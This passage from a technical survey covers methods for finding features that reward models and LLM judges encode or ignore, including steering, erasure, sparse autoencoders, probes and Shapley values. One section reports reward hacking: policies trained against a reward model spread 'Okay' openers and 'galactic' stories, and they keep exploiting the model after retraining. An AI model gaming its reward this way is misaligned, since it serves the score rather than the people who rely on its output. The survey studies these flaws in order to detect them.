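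For these reasons, the negative correlations are weak evidence about reward models in general. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a correlation of 0.32 between attribution and causal effect in scalar reward models, close to the 0.31 they found for 41 LLM judges. A correlation of this size is also too weak for attribution to replace an intervention. Dividing a score among features instead of components, for example with Shapley values, raises further problems when the features are correlated.

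### Adding a feature direction

Another intervention moves the representation in a direction associated with a feature. The developer collects pairs of answers that have more and less of the feature, averages the difference between their activations, and scales this average difference d to length 1:

v = d / ‖d‖

The developer then adds αv to the activations of other answers, which is called steering, and plots the change in score for several values of α.

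The *reward-lens* study did this for six concepts, with α between −2 and 2. The plots for Skywork were almost perfectly straight lines, which the study takes as a strong sign that the network represents the concept as a linear direction. But the library adds the vector at the final layer by default, just before the readout. There, ignoring normalisation, the formula alone guarantees a straight line:

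w·(h + αv) + b = r + α(w·v)

The slope is w·v, which is the length of w times the cosine between w and v. Dividing each slope by its cosine gives about the same number for every concept, as we would expect if the study added its vectors at the default layer.

| Concept | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
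| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The slopes therefore add almost nothing to the cosines, and they don't require an intervention. Since d is the average difference between the two sets of example answers, w·d is the average difference in their scores, which a developer could obtain by scoring the examples. Multiplying the slope by the length of d gives the same number, apart from the effect of normalisation.

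The straight line shows that w has a component along v, but not that v represents only the named concept or that editing an answer to have more of that concept would raise its score. For example, confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, yet both have positive slopes of similar size. The examples with more of each concept may share some other property, such as being more complete.

In the study's own text comparisons, Skywork gave lower scores to answers that were longer, more confident or more sycophantic, even though the verbosity, confidence and agreement directions all have positive slopes. The study suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. Each comparison used only two or three pairs, so the results are weak evidence, but they show why a positive slope at the final layer isn't enough to conclude that the model rewards a feature.

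ArmoRM's slopes were only about 1% as large as Skywork's, but its scores are on a much smaller scale. Relative to each model's average score difference on helpfulness pairs, the slope for the helpfulness direction was 0.13 in Skywork and about 0.10 in ArmoRM. The cosines are better evidence that ArmoRM's average weight vector doesn't align closely with these directions, because they don't depend on the scale of the scores. ArmoRM's cosines were much smaller than Skywork's, and none was above 0.080.

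Adding a vector at an earlier layer is a real test of whether the score depends on it, because the remaining layers can amplify, cancel or ignore it. Xu and colleagues did this with directions for surface cues, such as the note about unhelpful reviews. Adding a cue's direction to the activations for an ordinary answer lowered its score, and subtracting it from those for an answer with the cue brought the score back close to its original value. The cue's own direction shifted scores 2 to 2.5 times as much as a direction for a different cue, which shifted them 2.8 to 4.5 times as much as a random direction of the same size. So some of the effect is specific to the cue, and some may come from a more general direction for low scores.

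Xu and colleagues tuned the size of each vector to produce the largest shift that kept at least 93% of the judge's outputs valid and preserved enough of the ranking, so the size of the effect doesn't show how strongly the cue affects ordinary answers. For the reviewer note, they used layer 31 of 32, which left at most one layer to process the change. They claim only that the directions are sufficient to move the score, and leave open whether the judge normally uses them.

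### Erasing a feature

The developer can also remove a feature from the activations and see whether the score changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature from the activations at one layer.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every activation vector.
3. Repeat with new probes until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
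4. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations and measure the change in its output.

They tested the procedure on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, by erasing grammatical properties from its final representation. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The last three columns of the table give BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Original | Property erased | Random control |
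|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could easily decode where phrases started, but erasing this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. Erasing part of speech reduced accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing the same number of dimensions at random. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because erasing them removed 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as harmful. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure affected BERT's accuracy.

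The results also depended on whether the word to be predicted was visible to BERT, as it was in these tests. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the random control. A feature that seems unused on one set of inputs may matter a little on another.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a single formula that makes the smallest possible average change to the representation. For a feature that is either present or absent, let d be the difference between the mean representations of answers with and without it, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix. The edited representation is

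h′ = h − d × [d·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [d·Σ⁻¹d]

Afterwards the two groups have the same mean. *LEACE* proves that the means are equal if and only if no linear predictor of the feature has a lower loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss, such as log loss. If the coordinates of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the formula only removes the part of h that lies along d. *MidSteer* (2026) identifies this removal with the way steering methods delete a concept.

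Erasing a feature just before a linear readout has the same weakness as adding one there. The score changes by −w·d times the fraction in the formula, so it changes only if the two groups have different average scores. Suppose the judge gives length a weight of 0.5 and factual errors a weight of 0, and inaccurate answers are on average 2 units longer than accurate ones. Then d has a length component of 2 and an error component of 1, and w·d is 1. Erasing the error feature changes the scores even though the judge gives it no weight, because the edit also removes some of the length. Estimating d from answers balanced for length avoids this.

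If erasing a feature at an earlier layer doesn't change the score, the score may still depend on that feature. Linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces that later layers may use, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors can sometimes still recover the erased concept. *LEACE* also describes concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure at every layer in turn. This gives later layers fewer chances to recover the feature, but it changes the network more.

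### Combining encoding and response

A diagnosis needs to test both whether the model encodes a feature and whether its score responds to that feature. For example, Shaik and colleagues could predict from judges' activations which verdicts would change when the answers were swapped, but they describe this as a predictive signal, not as evidence of causal use. Text edits are usually the best way to test whether the score responds, because they test the whole path from the answer to the score and raters can compare the same versions. Patching and steering at earlier layers are more useful for finding where in the network the response arises.

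| | Score responds about as much as raters do | Score responds too little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Feature encoded at the readout's input | The judge uses the feature about as it should. Look for another cause of the errors. | The judge ignores the feature. Refit the readout and test it on new pairs. |
| Probe finds no encoding | The results conflict. The probe may be too weak, or the edit may have changed another feature. | The feature is probably missing, if a dedicated model can detect it in the full text. Check the judge's input first, then its backbone. |

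In a reward model with a linear readout, the developer can investigate the lower-left cell further. If the score reliably rises when the edit adds the feature, then w separates the edited versions from the originals. A new linear probe trained on enough of these pairs should separate them too. If it does, the first probe was too weak or its training answers were too different from the answers in these pairs. To learn whether the new probe has found the intended feature or a side effect of the rewriting, the developer can test it on pairs that people edited by hand.

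A score can also respond to a feature more strongly than raters do, or in the opposite direction, as with the LLM judges' preference for sycophancy. The feature is then overweighted or has the wrong sign, and may be why another feature has too little influence on the verdict. The average response can also be near zero because the judge rewards a feature on some prompts and penalises it on others, so the developer should check the results for each type of prompt before choosing a cell.

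## Finding features nobody listed

The tests so far mostly start with a feature somebody has already thought of, such as length or factual accuracy. If the judge's mistakes come from a feature nobody listed, those tests may find nothing wrong. A search through the judge's activations can find an ignored feature, but to find a missing one, the developer has to look in the preference data, the judge's errors and people's explanations of their choices.

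### Splitting the representation into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the active ones:

ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and c is a constant vector. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖², while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most activations at zero. After training, a language model usually names each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

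If the developer trains the autoencoder on the readout's own input, substituting into r = w·h + b gives

r = (w·c + b) + Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·(h − ĥ)

so each feature contributes f·(w·d) to the score. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a w·d of −0.3 lowers the score by 1.2.

The last term is the part of the score that no feature explains. It can be large even when the reconstruction is good, because the autoencoder is trained without using w. If w has length 3 and the reconstruction error has length 1, the unexplained part can be anything from −3 to 3. The developer should therefore check how well the features reproduce both h and the score differences between answers.

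At an earlier layer, w·d no longer gives a feature's effect, so the developer has to remove the feature from the activations and run the remaining layers again. With tens of thousands of features, the developer can save time by first estimating their effects from the score's gradient, then removing only the most promising features.

Ranking features by contribution finds the ones a judge relies on heavily, including spurious ones. It won't find ignored features, because their w·d is close to zero. To find those, the developer can apply the residual test to every sparse feature and look for ones that predict the judge's errors but contribute little to its score. This will still miss some ignored features, because an autoencoder can leave out a feature that barely changes h without losing much reconstruction accuracy.

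### What sparse features have shown so far

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose readout uses only sparse features. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, discarded the layers above it and learned one readout weight per feature. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The reward is the sum of the feature activations, each multiplied by its weight.

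This design leaves no part of the score unexplained, but information that the active features don't carry can't reach the readout. A poor autoencoder could therefore turn an ignored feature into a missing one. Zhang and colleagues also trained the layers below the autoencoder on preference data, which may have moved some of the lost information back into the features.

The reward model built on sparse autoencoder features scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a full-size Skywork reward model based on Llama 8B. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4. Sparse features therefore needn't make a reward model less accurate, although the main results don't include a comparison with an ordinary readout from the same middle layer.

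GPT-4o named the features, and some of the names are doubtful. It described one feature with a positive weight as "ethical considerations", but one of that feature's three published examples is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Two of the three examples for "calculations and programming" show a final answer in a box. Wrong solutions can also have boxed answers, so the model may be rewarding a format.

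Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for other answers. But under the formula, the weight has no effect on the score when the feature is inactive, so the experiment mainly shows which answers activate the feature.

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues looked for traces of feedback in language models after preference training, rather than in reward models. In one task, the reward was based on sentiment ratings for individual words. They trained probes on sparse features from the five layers that training had changed most. The rank correlations between the probes' predicted values and the words' actual ratings were 0.023, 0.042 and 0.093 for three small models. Only the last was significant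 after correcting for three tests (p = 0.014, threshold 0.017). The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, classifying 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative words correctly.

Marks and colleagues then had GPT-4 pick out the features whose descriptions were relevant to the task, and removed them. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, but stayed at 1.43 in the third. The reported results don't include a comparison with removing an equal number of unrelated features, so some of the drop may come from general damage to the models.

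They acknowledge that autoencoders can learn features that aren't in the model, or merge several features into one. As a partial check, they trained two autoencoders of different sizes for each layer and explained only the features that were most similar in both.

Neither study tests whether an autoencoder finds features that a developer would miss by reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they share and editing it in or out. A fair comparison would give both methods the same time and count how many of the proposed features are confirmed on new answers. An autoencoder may be more useful once the developer has a guess, because it can show which other features an edit changed by accident.

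### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers can also use a reward model to score every possible answer to a prompt, if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma models about 256,000. The paper calls the highest-scoring tokens optimal and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal.

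For one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder". Most of the lowest-scoring tokens were slurs or words for violence, but "pathologist", which few developers would have thought to test, scored −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. Capitalization also affected the score. "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "Love" 4.28, which is a 57% preference for "LOVE" under the Bradley-Terry formula.

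Christian and colleagues found that models with similar training differed greatly, and that the models scored more common tokens higher. When they extended the search to longer phrases, they also found that the models undervalued references to some groups, including Black people and Jews. They suggest that this may be a side effect of training the models to be harmless. The preference data may not be the only cause of such biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models inherit some of their values from the language models they start from.

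The rankings also depend on the prompt. The models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, but a negatively worded prompt reversed this. One-word answers are also unlike most of what a judge scores, since they can't contain a badly organised argument or a false claim. A low-scoring token is therefore only a lead, and the developer should test it by adding the word to full answers to several prompts.

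### Labelling the preference data

Searching the preference data can reveal features that the judge doesn't encode. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, started with a longer list than usual. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 answer pairs, for 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the dataset is supposed to teach. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident. They then regressed a reward model's scores on the labels:

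r = αᵢ + Σ β_τ t_τ + ε

Here t_τ is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't, αᵢ accounts for whatever the two texts in pair i share, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β_τ is the difference in score between texts with and without the feature when the other labels are the same.

The reward model scored harmless texts 2.09 points higher than harmful ones. An earlier version, which hadn't been trained on this dataset, scored them 0.85 points lower. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 in the earlier version to 0.81. To find out whether 0.81 is too high, a developer would need to fit the same features to the raters' choices and compare the relative weights, as in the lens model.

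The regression still covers only 19 features, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way of identifying spoilers. The reward model's errors could suggest more features, but many of those errors may be bad labels. After training, the reward model disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times. (These rates appear to leave out pairs where GPT-4 Turbo favoured neither answer.) Either the raters made mistakes, or both models misjudge the same things. Having people relabel the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times would keep a developer from looking for a missing feature to explain labelling mistakes.

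### Letting the data supply the features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, don't start with a list. Their method has three steps:

1. A general text-embedding model turns each answer into a vector. They subtract one answer's vector from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, with 32 features and about four active per pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model then uses the description to label 300 held-out pairs, and they keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its values.
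3. For each remaining feature, a logistic regression estimates how it affects the raters' choices when the difference in length is held constant.

Because the embeddings come from a separate model, this method can find features that the judge doesn't encode. The table lists some of the features the method found in five datasets, with the change in how often an answer wins when it has the feature.

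| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

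The 32 features predicted raters' choices with an average AUROC of 0.672 across seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. The reward model therefore uses some information that the features miss.

Raters in one dataset had explained their choices in writing, but the method didn't use these explanations. A language model found that 60.4% of them matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The roughly 40% that matched no active feature would be a good place to look for unlisted features, although some are too short or vague to match anything.

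The method can't find a feature that the embeddings don't encode. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Their method would therefore probably miss the false claim about mitochondria. It also can't measure a preference for something that never differs between the answers in a pair, and what differs depends on the dataset. Answers in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and whether they refuse, while those in Community Alignment differ more in topic and values.

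These features explain the raters' choices, but they don't yet show why the judge errs. To find out, the developer can run the residual test on each feature, then probe the judge for the ones that predict its errors. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) offers another source of candidate features by turning preference data into written principles. AI annotators evaluate these principles, and a developer can inspect them for biases.

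### Flaws that spread during training

Some features that a judge rewards are too rare in ordinary answers to stand out. Training a language model to maximise the judge's score can make them common. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used such training to find flaws automatically. Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 recent answers with their scores and looked for undesirable behaviour in the ones that scored above average for their prompt. It could propose one new flaw at a time, with examples from at least two prompts. A third model then checked later answers for the flaw, and each flaw it found in an answer lowered that answer's reward.

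In clinical counselling, this produced a list of 20 flaws. To see how common such patterns become without penalties, Baldo and colleagues also trained a language model on the reward model's score alone and tested it on held-out prompts. The share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". The scores given by the reward model kept rising, but the counselling model's score on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37.

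A rater comparing two replies would have little reason to object to a single "Okay", so these patterns could easily go unnoticed in preference data. A pattern might also spread for reasons unrelated to the reward, so a developer can check whether the reward model favours it by removing the "Okay" from a sample of replies and scoring them again.

Even a long list of flaws may be incomplete. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the flaws they had found. A language model trained against the new version still exploited it, mostly in different ways.

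### Pairs that the judge can't separate

People can also help identify a feature if the developer shows them pairs of answers where several raters agree on which is better but the judge scores both about the same. If the judge's representations of the two answers are also nearly identical, the judge may be missing whatever the raters noticed. If the representations are far apart, the judge is more likely to be ignoring it, although the distance could come from differences that don't affect quality.

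A short distance doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because h may encode the feature in a direction along which all answers differ only slightly, and a readout could amplify that direction. So the developer should ask people what distinguishes the answers, label more answers for the feature those people name, and train a probe for it.

Asking raters for reasons can be more informative than asking for more verdicts. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* collects people's preferences about individual features as well as whole examples. If someone says they prefer a mushroom because of its colour and shape, this may imply that its weight doesn't matter to them. The method also uses people's descriptions in ordinary language to infer which features matter. These descriptions could name a feature the developer hadn't listed, though people don't always know what influenced their choice.

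### Corrections that no weighting explains

A person's choices can show that a list of features is incomplete before anyone knows what is missing. This inference is useful in robotics, where a person may correct a robot by pushing its arm onto a different path. Suppose a robot carries coffee across a desk, and path length is the only feature it takes into account. The inference then has five steps:

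1. Treat each correction as a choice between the robot's path and the person's. Let Δφ be the difference in the known features and θ their weights, scaled to a fixed overall size. The probability of the correction is σ(β θ·Δφ), where β is the estimated confidence that the known features explain the person's choices. If β is 0, the model predicts them no better than a coin toss.
2. Collect some corrections. In five cases, the person pushes the arm around a laptop, which makes the path 2 units longer. In five others, there is no laptop and the person straightens out a detour, which makes the path 2 units shorter.
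3. Fit θ and β together. A preference for long paths explains the first five corrections but contradicts the others, and a preference for short paths does the opposite. The best fit is β = 0, which gives every correction a probability of 0.5.
4. Check whether the person is just inconsistent, because this would also lower β. If they make the same corrections when the same situations come up again, something outside the list is probably guiding them.
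5. Add a candidate feature and refit. Suppose each unit of length now costs 1 and passing over the laptop costs 4. Going around the laptop adds 2 to the cost and saves 4, and straightening a detour saves 2. All ten corrections now make sense, so the estimated confidence rises.

No weight on the known feature fits here, whereas any weight fitted the demonstrations in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

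The same reasoning applies to raters who choose between answers. If two raters agree 90% of the time but the best weighting of the listed features predicts their choices only 55% of the time, the list is probably incomplete. The features might also combine in a way that a weighted sum can't express.

The judge may represent a feature that isn't on the list. To test this, the developer can use the coordinates of h in place of the listed features, which amounts to refitting the readout.

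### Confirming candidates on new data

A search through many features will turn up some that predict the judge's errors only by chance. Zhang and colleagues' larger model has 65,536 features, so with a threshold of p < 0.05, we would expect about 3,300 false positives even if no feature were related to the errors. Revel and colleagues and Movva and colleagues both use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. On 1,000 pairs, a feature would need a correlation of about 0.10 with the errors to meet the corrected threshold in a search of 32 features, and about 0.16 in a search of 65,536.

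The correction only works if the developer counts every test. A person or language model that reads high-scoring answers may consider and drop many patterns before proposing one, and nobody counts the dropped ones. The developer should therefore test each proposal on prompts that were not used in the search. If the search yields 20 candidates, the correction in this second test only has to account for those 20. The second test also gives a better estimate of each feature's effect, because the candidates that looked strongest in the search were probably helped by chance.

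The developer should check the features' names separately. In Movva and colleagues' test on 300 held-out pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 between a description and its feature would be statistically significant even after correcting for 32 features. But the description would explain only about 3% of the variation in the feature, so the developer should check the size of the correlation as well as its significance. It is also safer to have people label the new answers for the named property and test whether those labels predict the judge's errors than to rely on the autoencoder's feature, which may predict the errors even if its name is wrong.

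## How each diagnosis depends on assumptions about the model

After finding a feature that predicts the judge's errors, a developer still has to decide whether the judge lacks the feature or ignores it. Two developers can run sound tests on the same judge and disagree, because the answer also depends on their assumptions, such as which readouts they allow and whose preferences they treat as correct.

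### When quality depends on a combination

Suppose a good answer complies with a harmless request and refuses a harmful one. Let a be 1 if the request is harmful, and let b be 1 if the answer complies. Quality is then a XOR b.

| Request | Answer | a | b | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful | Complies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Complies | 0 | 1 | 1 |

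Suppose also that the representation h has one coordinate for a and one for b, and that the four cases are equally common. A linear readout gives the score w₁a + w₂b + c. The good cases score w₁ + c and w₂ + c, and the bad cases score w₁ + w₂ + c and c. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so no choice of weights gives good answers a higher average score than bad ones. The AUROC is always 0.5, and logistic regression can't get its log loss below 0.693. A readout that can also multiply the coordinates gets every case right, because

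quality = a + b − 2ab

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ran this test on two binary features they had mixed into 64-dimensional vectors. The label was whether the two features were equal. A linear probe reached 50.1% balanced accuracy and a quadratic probe reached 100%.

If the developer allows only linear readouts, h contains no usable information about quality, so the judge is missing features. Allowing products as well changes the diagnosis to ignored features, because h then contains everything the judge needs, and the same 0.693 of log loss moves from the form gap to the readout shortfall. Which description is more useful depends on the available repairs. Someone has to change the backbone if the only readout they can refit is a linear layer, but not if they can put a small network on top of h.

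When a reward model compares two answers to one prompt, *a* has the same value for both and cancels. A linear readout of these two coordinates would therefore prefer refusals on every prompt or on none. Real reward models can avoid this if their earlier layers compute the combination of the two. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that the XOR of two features is often linearly readable in language models.

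The gap between linear and nonlinear probes can be much smaller on real data. Lee and Kondor trained one linear probe to detect risky prompts and another to detect refusals, then combined their scores to detect two kinds of wrong answer: refusing a safe prompt and complying with a risky one. A linear combination of the scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, and a combination that could also multiply them reached 0.976. The linear result would have been close to 0.5 if the four combinations of safe or risky prompt with refusal or compliance had been equally common, so some of them were probably rare.

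### How much work a probe may do

A large enough probe could reconstruct an answer's text from h and check the facts itself. It would find the error in almost any representation, but mostly through its own computation. Restricting the probe creates the opposite risk, because a linear probe can miss information that is present, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

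Lee and Kondor propose a principle for choosing the permitted probes. Suppose two language models both end in a linear readout and give identical output scores for every input. Whether a feature counts as encoded shouldn't depend on which of the two the developer examines. Lee and Kondor prove that, under certain conditions, each model's final representation is a linear transformation of the other's, plus a constant shift if the readouts have constants. So if the family of probes includes one that works on the first model, it should include the equivalent probe for the second. Among families of limited size, only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this requirement. Linear probes have degree 1, and probes that can multiply two coordinates have degree 2.

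The principle doesn't determine which degree the developer should choose, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that it may not hold in earlier layers. It also doesn't cover scalar reward models, because the proof requires at least as many independent outputs as h has coordinates. A language model's vocabulary usually provides enough, but a reward model has only one output. Two reward models can give identical scores even if one encodes factual errors but gives them zero weight and the other doesn't encode them at all.

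Richer probes are also harder to fit. A full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear one. Lee and Kondor saw this difficulty with far fewer inputs when they tested whether a subject and verb agreed in number. They trained linear probes for grammatical properties, which gave 60 scores per example, and then combined the scores in three ways. Across three sizes of the Pythia language model, the AUROC was 0.73–0.76 for a linear combination, 0.82–0.87 for a full quadratic one, and 0.90–0.96 for the product of two weighted sums. The full quadratic probe had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training data, so it had overfitted. A developer who suspects a combination can likewise train linear probes for the parts and then multiply two weighted sums of their scores. This limits how much the probe itself computes, but it only works if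 the developer can guess the parts.

The developer can check how much a probe contributes by running it on something that lacks the trained model's computation. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes recovered the board state much better than linear probes did when run on the trained network, but hardly any better when run on a network with random weights. This suggests that the information came from training.

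A similar control gave the opposite result in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), which looked for spatial relations in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In an early layer, a nonlinear probe scored 0.214 on the paper's measure of spatial information, well above the linear probe's score. But the same kind of probe scored 0.218 when given only a plain list of the caption's words, so the probe on CLIP may itself have worked out the relation from the words.

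Even a nonlinear probe can miss information that affects the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 pairs of a language model and a task. The logit lens decoded the answer in 61 pairs, and a trained version of the lens decoded it in one more. In another five, only a small neural network could decode it. No decoder recovered the answer in the remaining five, but adding a task vector to the activations still steered the model.

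### One model, several measures of use

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared the information in a model's activations with its answers. They tested language models, not judges, on who is to leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". The answer is John, although Mary is the nearest noun to "leave". If "told" replaces "promised", the answer is Mary. The test had 48 items in English, Chinese and German, and the nearest noun was the right answer in half of them.

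For each of seven models, accuracy was measured in three ways: from its answers, from its unembedding applied to each layer, and from linear probes. Averaged over all items, the probes were at least as accurate as the unembedding, which was at least as accurate as the answers. Part of the probes' advantage comes from the method, which takes their best accuracy over many layers and combinations of positions. A probe that guessed would get at least 29 of 48 items (60.4%) right about one time in ten, so the best of dozens could easily reach 60.4%, which was the best probe accuracy for one of the models.

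Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode the right answer but often fail to use it when the nearest noun is wrong. The table gives their results on those 24 items for two models.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | Qwen3-14B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a direct question | 25.0% | 79.2% |
| Choice between two paraphrases | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| Two other formats, averaged over option order | 50.0% and 64.6% | 93.8% and 95.8% |
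| Best linear probe | 90.3% | 100% |
| Probe tested on verbs it hadn't seen | About 60% or less | 88.9% |

The smaller model's probe seems to have learned which verbs go with which answer, since it lost at least 30 points on unseen verbs. On those verbs, it does no better than the model's own answers in the order-averaged formats. The larger model's probe loses far fewer points on unseen verbs, but the model itself also answers almost every item correctly in the order-averaged formats. So there is no clear evidence of an ignored feature in either model, although comparing the first and fourth rows suggests one in both.

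### Two features that always move together

The choice of attribution method can also determine whether a judge appears to use a feature. Let z₁ be an answer's accuracy and z₂ its length, both measured relative to their averages. Suppose the judge's score is z₂, and z₁ = z₂ for every answer in the data.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a score among features. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected score. Let v(S) be the expected score when we know only the features in S. With two features there are two orders, so the share for accuracy is

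φ₁ = ½[v(z₁) − v(∅)] + ½[v(z₁, z₂) − v(z₂)]

Take an answer with z₁ = z₂ = 2. With no information the expected score is the average, so v(∅) = 0. Once we know the length, the score is 2, so v(z₂) and v(z₁, z₂) are both 2. The two common versions of the method differ only in v(z₁):

1. Interventional Shapley values set accuracy to 2 and draw the length from the whole dataset. The average length is 0, so v(z₁) = 0. Accuracy gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0, and length gets 2.
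2. Conditional Shapley values draw the length only from answers with an accuracy of 2. These all have length 2, so v(z₁) = 2. Accuracy gets ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 1, and length gets the other 1.

Both calculations are correct. The interventional value measures how the score would change if we edited the accuracy and left the length alone, while the conditional value measures how much knowing the accuracy changes the score we expect. A developer looking for ignored features needs the interventional value, because a feature is ignored when changing it doesn't change the score.

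Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the difference in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The interventional method gave body mass index no credit because the model didn't use it, but the conditional method gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use.

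"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the right choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. In a model of loan defaults, changing the features with the highest interventional values lowered an applicant's predicted risk much more than changing those with the highest conditional values. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, conditional values found more of the 40 than interventional values did.

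The main objection to interventional values is that they score feature combinations that never occur in the data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version in risk management for this reason, while Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all uses. Some unseen combinations matter for a reward model, because a language model trained on this judge's score could learn to write long, inaccurate answers even if the original data contained none. Others are impossible, such as a ten-word answer that quotes twenty sources, and the judge's score for them has no practical meaning.

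Probing can't determine whether the judge encodes accuracy in this example either. Accuracy and length are equal, so a probe for accuracy would be perfect even if h contained only length. The same results therefore fit a judge that is missing accuracy and one that ignores it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes giving credit to groups of correlated features. This would avoid the disagreement between the two methods, since both give accuracy and length a total of 2. But the developer still needs answers where accuracy and length differ to find out which one the judge encodes and uses.

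### Attributions that don't predict the effect of an edit

Even with a single feature, attribution can be a poor guide to what happens when someone edits an answer. Interventional Shapley values and a related method, integrated gradients, make the attributions add up to the answer's score minus the average score of some baseline answers. If a judge uses only length, length gets the whole difference. Consider two invented judges that score a 400-word answer, with an empty answer as the baseline:

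- One judge's score rises from 0 to 1 over the first 200 words and then stays there. The attribution to length is 1, but adding a few words to the answer changes nothing.
- Another judge's score falls from 1 to 0 over the first 200 words, then climbs steadily and passes 1 at 400 words. The attribution is 0, but every extra word raises the score.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size, for any attribution and any behaviour near the answer being scored, some model has both. A developer who relies only on the attribution to tell whether the score responds to a feature therefore can't be sure of doing better than random guessing.

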